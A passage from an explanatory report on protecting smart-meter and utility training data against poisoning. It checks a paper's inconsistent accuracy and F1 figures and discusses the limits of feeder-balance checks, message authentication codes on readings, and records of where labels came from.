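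The researchers inserted 500 false values into about 2.08 million readings from one household. They report that the method detected 99.88% of the false values and flagged 0.25% of the genuine ones, with an accuracy of 99.61% and an F1 of 99.79%. These figures are inconsistent, because accuracy is a weighted average of the share of false values detected and the share of genuine values not flagged, so it must lie between 99.75% and 99.88%.

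The reported F1 score is further off. Flagging 0.25% of the genuine readings would produce about 5,190 false alarms, compared with 499 or 500 correct ones. Fewer than one alarm in eleven would be correct, and F1 would be about 16%. The reported scores do not match the test the paper describes, though they may come from a different, more balanced set of readings.

### Labels, appliances and later changes

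These checks examine readings, so they cannot find a false label. If a utility wrongly records a thief as honest after an inspection, every reading in the file may still match what the meter sent. Finding the mistake requires another inspection or other evidence about the customer.

Feeder checks also cannot detect false readings from behind the household meter. An attacker could move 500 Wh from the dryer's record to the oven's without changing the home's total. Room temperatures are not part of the energy balance. An appliance model therefore needs its own checks, such as comparing the sum of the circuit readings with the main meter, or one thermometer with others nearby.

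Someone can also alter a record after it has passed the checks. Yue lists disgruntled employees, employees' mistakes and contractors with site access among the internal threats to forecasting data. An analyst's copy of the database is especially exposed because no bill depends on it. Rerunning the checks on the final training file would catch some of these changes, but not those small enough to pass.

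### Authentication and a record of changes

Authentication can detect whether a reading was changed after it left the meter, even if the new value looks plausible. A meter can use a secret key to calculate a short code from each reading, the time it was taken and the meter's number. If someone changes 3.1 kWh to 2.1 kWh without knowing the key, the code no longer matches the reading. Including the time prevents an attacker from passing off an old reading as a new one.

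Authentication does not show that a reading was true when the meter sent it. A customer who routes power around the meter, or an attacker who controls its software, will produce false readings with valid codes. Feeder totals are more useful against these attacks, so the two methods complement each other. Yue's project likewise adds anomaly detection to a utility's existing IT security.

Banerjee and colleagues call their method "key-less authentication", but it only tests whether a reading lies in a plausible range, so anyone who sends a plausible number will pass. They also note that IEC 61850, a communication standard for power grids, did not include security features, and that major weaknesses remain despite the security measures in a later standard, IEC 62351. These weaknesses are reasons to protect the data in transit, but they do not measure how much cryptographic authentication would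 reduce poisoning.

To protect against later changes, a utility would have to keep the codes with the readings and check them again just before training. Many systems discard the codes once a message has arrived. Estimated readings have no code from a meter, because the utility's software created them. The utility could sign these itself and mark them as estimates, so that analysts can decide whether to train on them.

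Labels and weather data need a similar record of their origin. For each label, the utility could store who assigned it, when, and on what evidence. It could make old records read-only and save any correction as a new entry beside the original. If it later discovers that someone misused a contractor's account, it can find every record changed through that account, restore the earlier values, and retrain any models that used the altered values.
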